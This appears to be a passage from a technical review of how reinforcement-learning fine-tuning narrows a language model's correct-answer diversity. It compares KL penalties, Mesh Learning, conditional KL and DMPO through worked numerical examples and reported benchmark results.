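According to a further theorem, a fixed KL penalty can't always prevent the concentration, because a large enough difference in reward between strategies outweighs it. The theorem treats each strategy as having a fixed average reward. Suppose two strategies are equally common and succeed 90% and 60% of the time. At β = 0.01, the theorem's target makes the better one e^30, or about ten trillion, times as likely as the other. But the exact tilt over individual answers also removes the failures within each strategy, which leaves the two with about 60% and 40% of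 the probability, in proportion to their success rates. So the theorem may describe how training behaves, but the exact target doesn't have this concentration.

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, has two parts. Before training, a stronger language model writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each problem, and the model makes a group of attempts with each. During training, a penalty compares how much the correct solutions under each method have gained in probability since the start. It holds back the fastest-growing method and helps the slowest, without opposing growth that all of them share. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-4B, in per cent:

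| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with method descriptions | Best standard recipe | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 13.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| MATH-500 | 62.5 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.3 | 86.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 13.7 | 38.9 | 37.8 | 45.8 | 47.9 |

The descriptions alone did not improve GRPO, so the balancing penalty seems to matter. The largest gain was on a competition with 30 problems and four attempts at each, so it amounts to 16 more correct attempts out of 120. With 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning led the competing methods by about 30 points on the two AIME tests, as would be expected if it had preserved more strategies.

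### Entropy lost from wrong answers and from right ones

Entropy usually falls during this kind of training, and researchers often take the fall as a sign of lost diversity. But a model that stops making a hundred different mistakes also loses entropy, and nobody misses the mistakes. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, separate the two effects. Let ρ be the probability of a correct answer, H⁺ the entropy among correct answers and H⁻ the entropy among wrong ones. The total entropy is then

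H = h(ρ) + ρ·H⁺ + (1 − ρ)·H⁻,

where h(ρ) = −ρ·log ρ − (1 − ρ)·log(1 − ρ), which never exceeds 0.69 nats. In their experiments H⁻ was usually several times as large as H⁺. Higher accuracy then lowers the total even if the correct answers stay exactly as varied as before.

They propose to penalise only the loss among correct answers. Conditional KL is the divergence between the trained model's distribution over correct answers and the reference model's distribution over correct answers. A problem with two correct solutions and 100 equally likely wrong answers shows how it differs from the ordinary penalty:

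| Model | Solution 1 | Solution 2 | All wrong answers | Total entropy | Entropy among correct | Ordinary KL | Conditional KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 12% | 8% | 80% | 4.32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate and varied | 54% | 36% | 10% | 1.39 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Accurate and collapsed | 89.1% | 0.9% | 10% | 0.84 | 0.06 | 1.56 | 0.46 |

The collapsed model has lost 3.48 nats of entropy, but 2.93 of them come from its higher accuracy. The ordinary penalty for the varied model is 1.15 nats, all because it is right more often, while its conditional KL is zero. Pass@k is the same for both trained models on this problem, because each is right 90% of the time. Losing the other solution would matter on a problem that only that solution's method can solve.

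For each correct answer in a group, the method computes log(current probability / reference probability) and subtracts the group's average over correct answers. It then deducts β times the result from that answer's reward. Suppose solution 1 has reached a probability of 81% and solution 2 is at 9%, and a group contains nine copies of solution 1 and one of solution 2, all correct. The log-ratios are 1.91 and 0.12, and their average over the ten answers is 1.73. The reward falls by 0.18β for each copy of solution 1 and rises by 1.61β for solution 2, which pushes their shares back towards the reference ratio of 60 to 40.

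Like other corrections that rely on the model's own samples, this one can't act on answers missing from those samples. In the fully collapsed model, ten correct answers include no copy of solution 2 about 90% of the time. All the log-ratios are then equal, so the penalty has no effect. The correction also preserves the base model's balance between solutions without improving it, and it counts two wordings of one idea as two answers.

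Huang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for up to 20 passes through the data. A conditional penalty of strength 1 preserved the entropy among correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty of strength 0.3, and gave higher accuracy. Training without a penalty did best on tests that resembled the training problems but collapsed on the hardest competition problems. The conditional penalty still had a drawback, because changing the weights for one answer also affects others.

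Raising the sampling temperature restores total entropy but does not fully restore coverage. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, perhaps because a higher temperature brings back wrong answers along with right ones.

### When a KL penalty preserves useful variety

Results on the ordinary KL penalty conflict. In the summarisation study, a stronger penalty reduced diversity. Yue and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. As in the 1-or-2 task, a penalty that weak can't keep a model close to its starting point, but this doesn't explain why pass@128 fell.

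A strong penalty has the opposite problem, because it limits learning most where the base model is weak. With unscaled rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.3, the exact target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 28. A problem that the base model solves 20% of the time can reach 87%, but one that it solves 1% of the time can reach only 22%. Conditional KL avoids this limit because its ideal target is always the base model restricted to correct answers. The ordinary penalty approaches that target only as β goes to zero.

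In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the trade-off in a setting small enough to analyse, training a one-layer language model to find paths through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs of start and end points, but the number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until only one remained for each pair. Test accuracy then fell too. With a penalty, the model kept many paths but had lower training accuracy. A stronger penalty preserved more paths and lowered training accuracy further. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps if the base model is already capable. Under the penalty, a valid step that the base model rarely takes remains possible but rare.

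The loss continues at 100% accuracy because their method gives every correct path a reward of 1 and doesn't subtract the average, so each update still reinforces whichever paths were sampled. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that such random updates lower the expected entropy even if they average to zero, provided the entropy meets a condition on its curvature. In their experiments, subtracting a baseline from the reward reduced the loss of entropy. GRPO subtracts the average, so its updates vanish once every answer in a group is correct.

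Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which trains the model to predict the value of each next step. With a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for each impossible move, all valid next steps end up with the same score, so the model keeps its variety without a KL penalty. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the only reward was for complete correct paths.

A KL penalty also can't help if the rest of the objective favours common answers. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this with 100 possible actions, where two separate regions earned the same reward. GRPO covered both regions with any KL penalty above zero, but self-distillation collapsed onto one at every penalty strength they tried. The self-distillation teacher is given a sampled correct answer, which usually comes from the more common region, and then favours similar answers. Even the ideal self-distilled model can therefore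 widen the gap in probability between two correct answers, whereas an exact tilt preserves the ratio of their probabilities when their rewards are equal.

### Matching a distribution within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), which adds an explicit target to GRPO. For a group of answers with rewards r_i, the target share of answer i is proportional to exp(r_i/α), where α is a temperature. The model's share for answer i is proportional to exp(φ_i), where φ_i is that answer's average log-probability per token. DMPO penalises the average squared difference between the two sets of shares.

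The paper describes this as an approximation to forward KL but, as with TMPO, kinds of answer missing from the group have no effect. Averaging over tokens also hides most of the imbalance. Suppose two equally good answers of 1,000 tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.30 and −0.31. The model is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to write the first, yet DMPO computes shares of 50.25% and 49.75%, which leaves almost nothing to correct. The paper states in a proposition that a perfect match would make the model sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α), but that doesn't follow when the formula divides log-probabilities by length.

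DMPO nevertheless improved results on route planning and similar problems that have many valid solutions of differing quality. On a score that compares solutions with those of near-optimal solvers, DMPO reached 43.9% for problems in text and 43.1% for problems in pictures, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. Results also improved by 2.0% on mathematics and by 2.3% on tasks unlike the training problems. The better solutions are consistent with wider exploration, but these scores measure the quality of the answers and do not count how many different ones the model can still find.
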